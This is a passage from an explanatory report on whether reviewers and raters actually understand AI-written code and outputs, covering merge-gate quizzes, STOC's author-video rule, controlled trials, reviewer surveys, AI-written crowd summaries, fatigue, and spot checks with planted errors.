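*PR Quiz* (dkamm, 2025) tests the reviewer. When a reviewer approves a pull request, a language model writes multiple-choice questions about the change, and the team can block the merge until the reviewer passes. By default, the tool skips changes of fewer than 100 lines and allows ten minutes and three attempts.

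IslandBytes's *I built a merge gate that quizzes developers on their own code* describes a tool that tests the author instead. For each pull request, Commit Comprehension Gate presents three multiple-choice questions that only the person who opened the request may answer. Each quiz typically costs five to ten cents, so the main burden is the programmer's time.

This quiz is easy to defeat because the author can retry it as often as necessary. If each question has four options, there are only 64 possible sets of answers. The tool also hides the answer key in the comment that contains the questions, in an encoding that anyone can reverse.

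For sign-off, testing the approver makes more sense than testing the author. An author who understands the change can answer the reviewer's questions, but the reviewer can still approve it without reading it. One programmer who commented on dkamm's *A GitHub Action that quizzes you on a pull request* described a bug in code written by an employee who was later laid off. The code's two reviewers still worked there, but neither could explain what it did.

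Unlike a delayed summary, a quiz also gives raters a score, so they don't have to judge their own understanding. That avoids the problem of raters who write a poor summary and approve the output anyway. But *PR Quiz* asks its questions while the code is still available, so a reviewer can look up each answer without understanding the change as a whole.

### A video for every paper

The most prominent requirement of this kind comes from STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, the reason is that AI has made it much easier to write papers that make progress on important problems without understanding the problem or the field. The organizers worry about talks where authors cannot answer basic questions about their own papers.

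For the 2027 conference, authors therefore have to submit a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one of them appears on screen and explains the main results and the ideas behind the proofs. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* let authors use AI to prepare slides and organize the talk, but a human author has to give it. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, but they may reject a paper solely because its talk is poor.

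The video is therefore more of a deterrent and a resource for doubtful cases than a test that everyone has to pass. STOC lists 1,665 submissions, so watching every video once would take between 555 and 833 hours. Each of the 99 program committee members would spend about six to eight hours on videos, in addition to the time spent reading proofs.

Making a video can also take a long time. Huiberts (2026) reports in *The STOC Video* that a video for an earlier conference took half a week to make, although the new rule does not require anything so polished.

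Like Commit Comprehension Gate, the video tests the author, not the person who decides whether to accept the work. It also shows less about memory than a delayed summary would, because authors can prepare with the paper in front of them and read from notes. An author may also understand a flawed proof well enough to explain it clearly. STOC calls its new rules experiments and will not announce its accepted papers until February 2027.

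### Making programmers explain code before using it

The closest thing to a controlled trial of the requirement is Sankaranarayanan's (2026) *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*. The study randomly assigned 78 inexperienced programmers, who were students and recent graduates of coding courses, to three groups of 26 and gave them 90 minutes to build a web application for choosing university courses. One group wrote the code by hand, another could use AI-written code freely, and the third had to explain each block of AI-written code before adding it.

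A second AI system graded the explanations from 1 to 5. To score at least 3 and unlock the code, a programmer had to explain why it worked, not just what it did. Anyone who scored lower got guiding questions and tried again.

The researcher then turned off the AI systems and added a bug to each program. The bug made a course appear on a student's timetable but vanish when the page reloaded, because the program no longer waited for the server to confirm the enrollment. Participants had 30 minutes to fix the bug.

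| | Score of the finished program, out of 100 | Minutes spent building it | Fixed the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote code by hand | 65 | 88 | 18 of 26 (69%) |
| Used AI freely | 92 | 48 | 6 of 26 (23%) |
| Explained AI code first | 89 | 65 | 16 of 26 (62%) |

The requirement added about a third to the time it took to build the program, and far more people could repair it afterward. This is encouraging, but part of the benefit may have come from tutoring, because the AI grader gave hints after each failed attempt and participants needed 2.4 attempts on average.

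The other is that the tool asked everyone how the code handled "state updates," meaning changes to the data the program keeps track of, and the bug was in one of those updates. In the researcher's own example of a passing explanation, the app waits for the database's confirmation before updating the list of courses. People who had just explained this were well prepared to notice that the wait was missing. A bug in another part of the program would have been a fairer test.

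The trial also differed from sign-off in that it tested whether people could repair working code that someone had later broken, not whether they refused to accept bad code. The finished programs in the two AI groups scored about the same, so explaining the code did not noticeably improve what people accepted.

An earlier experiment found no clear benefit from a similar requirement. In *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code*, Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues (2024) had 82 computing students work with AI-written code in one of eight ways and then write similar code without help. One group had to answer questions about parts of the code before using it, and another had to find and fix errors that the tool had planted. A baseline group was shown the code with an explanation, and none of the other seven groups did reliably better.

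With only 10 or 11 students in each group, the experiment could have missed even a large benefit. Students who had to work out what each step should do before seeing its code averaged 58 out of 100, the highest of any group, while students who just saw the code averaged 32. In a second study with 42 students, an improved version of that technique brought students' beliefs about their own ability closer to their actual ability. Predicting a step before seeing it might suit raters too, because they could compare their own answer with the output.

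### What reviewers say they want

Professional reviewers say they already rely heavily on their own understanding when they review code from an AI system. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, October 2026) reports a survey of 239 practitioners from 31 countries, most of whom had reviewed more than 20 AI-written pull requests. Each practitioner answered the same questions about code written by people and code written mainly by AI.

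| | Human-written code | AI-written code |
|---|---|---|
| Approve mainly after reasoning through all critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Approve mainly because tests cover the risky behavior | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Block approval if they can't verify a part in time | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Approve anyway and document the uncertainty | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Want a statement that someone can explain and maintain the change | 16.3% | 33.9% |

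Reviewers required to write a summary or explanation would therefore be doing roughly what most of them say they do. The 44 percent who block changes they are uncertain about would also have a better way to tell when they are uncertain.

The survey measures what people say, though, and reviewers who believe they have reasoned through every critical case may be wrong, as readers often are about their own understanding. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept code changes labeled as human-written or AI-written. The label did not reliably affect their decisions, but they accepted more incorrect changes when the code was more complex, as one would expect if people approve code they can't follow.

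### Summaries written by an AI

The simplest way to defeat the requirement is to have an AI system write the summary. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid Mechanical Turk workers a dollar each to summarize a medical abstract in about 100 words, a task they expected to take around four minutes. They collected 46 summaries and estimated that workers had used a language model for 33 to 46 percent of them.

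The estimate comes from a program that the researchers trained to recognize ChatGPT's summaries of these abstracts. Records of what the workers typed and pasted support the estimate. At the stricter setting, the program flagged 15 summaries, all of which workers had pasted text into, and none of the five that workers had typed entirely by hand.

With so few summaries, even the stricter estimate of 33 percent could plausibly be as low as 20 or as high as 45. The estimate also dates from June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release, so the share could easily be higher today. It could also be lower among raters with a regular job, who have more to lose than these anonymous workers on a single task.

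An AI-written summary would remove the whole benefit, because reading someone else's keywords did not help readers judge their own understanding. Language models also weaken the case for asking raters to quote evidence, because a model can find a plausible excerpt in seconds.

One response is to forbid the use of language models. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), a follow-up to *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, tested instructions ranging from a request for the best human responses to a ban on ChatGPT with a warning about monitoring. Companies can also block pasting or record keystrokes, but a rater can still retype a summary from a phone.

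It may work better to remove the reasons for cheating. The summary mainly informs the rater, so it doesn't have to be well written, and a company could accept fragments or five keywords. The company should also give raters extra paid time to write it. If raters still have to finish 40 outputs in 400 minutes, each 4-minute summary leaves only 6 minutes for reading and checking, and a rater who wants to check properly has good reason to let a machine write the summary.

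### Empty answers, easy questions and fatigue

Raters who write their own summaries may still put little effort into them. In Sankaranarayanan's trial, 62 percent of the rejected explanations repeated the prompt or the names in the code without saying how the code worked. The AI grader caught these, which suggests that a company could screen out the emptiest answers automatically.

*Faster but Not Wiser* (2025) describes a stricter check from programming courses. A language model tries to rebuild the code from a student's explanation alone, and a closer match to the original indicates a more complete explanation. This would expose boilerplate, but a rater who accurately described a faulty program would still pass, because the check rewards fidelity to the original.

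Quizzes have a similar weakness if their questions cover the wrong things. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) found that programmers understood less of their code when they worked with coding agents than with chatbots. It used questions written by a language model. The researchers checked the recall questions, such as which functions appeared in the code, and found that the answer keys were almost always right. But a question with a correct answer can still test only memory for details. Students in the study by Kazemitabaar and colleagues complained that some of the questions they had to answer covered only surface-level knowledge or were about a line whose purpose was obvious.

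Questions about consequences are better. In one sample question from sphinx-ci, another quiz tool, a change cuts the number of times a program retries a failed operation from three to zero, and the reviewer must say what will happen to existing users. To answer, the reviewer has to work out how the program will behave, much as a reader does with an inference question. However, the model that writes the quiz may also misinterpret the code. One programmer commenting on *PR Quiz* asked what happens when it makes a mistake. Others pointed out that reviewers could get an AI system to answer the questions.

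Fatigue may be the hardest problem to design around. Students in the reading experiments usually summarized five or six texts in a session, but a rater might have to summarize 28 a day for months. In Sankaranarayanan's trial, people faced the requirement fewer than seven times on average, and 72 percent of them initially described it as annoying or an obstacle. Yet 64 percent of those who fixed the bug said the requirement was the only reason they had known where to look.

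Reviewing already takes a lot of time. *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (Dorner, Thode and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 100 developers at five companies, who spent a median of about three hours a week reviewing code. Almost half expected to spend more time on it in five years. If summaries added 40 percent, as in the cost example, the typical developer would spend more than an extra hour on reviews each week. A company could limit the extra time by requiring summaries only for long or high-stakes outputs, as *PR Quiz* does by skipping small changes.

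### Spot checks and planted errors

A company can check a few summaries carefully rather than all of them badly. After a rater scores a batch, a supervisor could choose one output at random, close it, and ask the rater what its conclusion depends on and what would change if a particular assumption were false. Follow-up questions are harder to prepare for than a written summary, and the supervisor has to understand only that one output.

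Raters may also read more carefully if they know they might be checked. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), an experiment on how well programmers understand AI-written code, did not tell participants at first that it would test their comprehension, so that they wouldn't study the code unusually closely. A company would want its raters to read that closely.

Spot checks still measure only whether raters understood an output. To find out whether they catch errors, a company can plant some, for example in one output out of 20. A rater who scores 40 outputs a day would then see about ten planted errors in a five-day week. That is too few to judge one person, because a rater who catches half of all errors in the long run would often catch as few as three or as many as seven. But 50 raters would together see about 500, enough to measure their average catch rate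 to within about four percentage points.

With a few weeks of such data, the company could require summaries for a random half of the batches and see whether raters catch more of the planted errors in that half. It would also have to count the good outputs raters reject, since people who expect errors sometimes report ones that aren't there. The planted errors need to resemble real ones, including gaps in the argument as well as wrong figures, or raters will learn to look for the planted kind. Someone also has to keep a list of the planted errors so that none that raters miss end up in an approved output.
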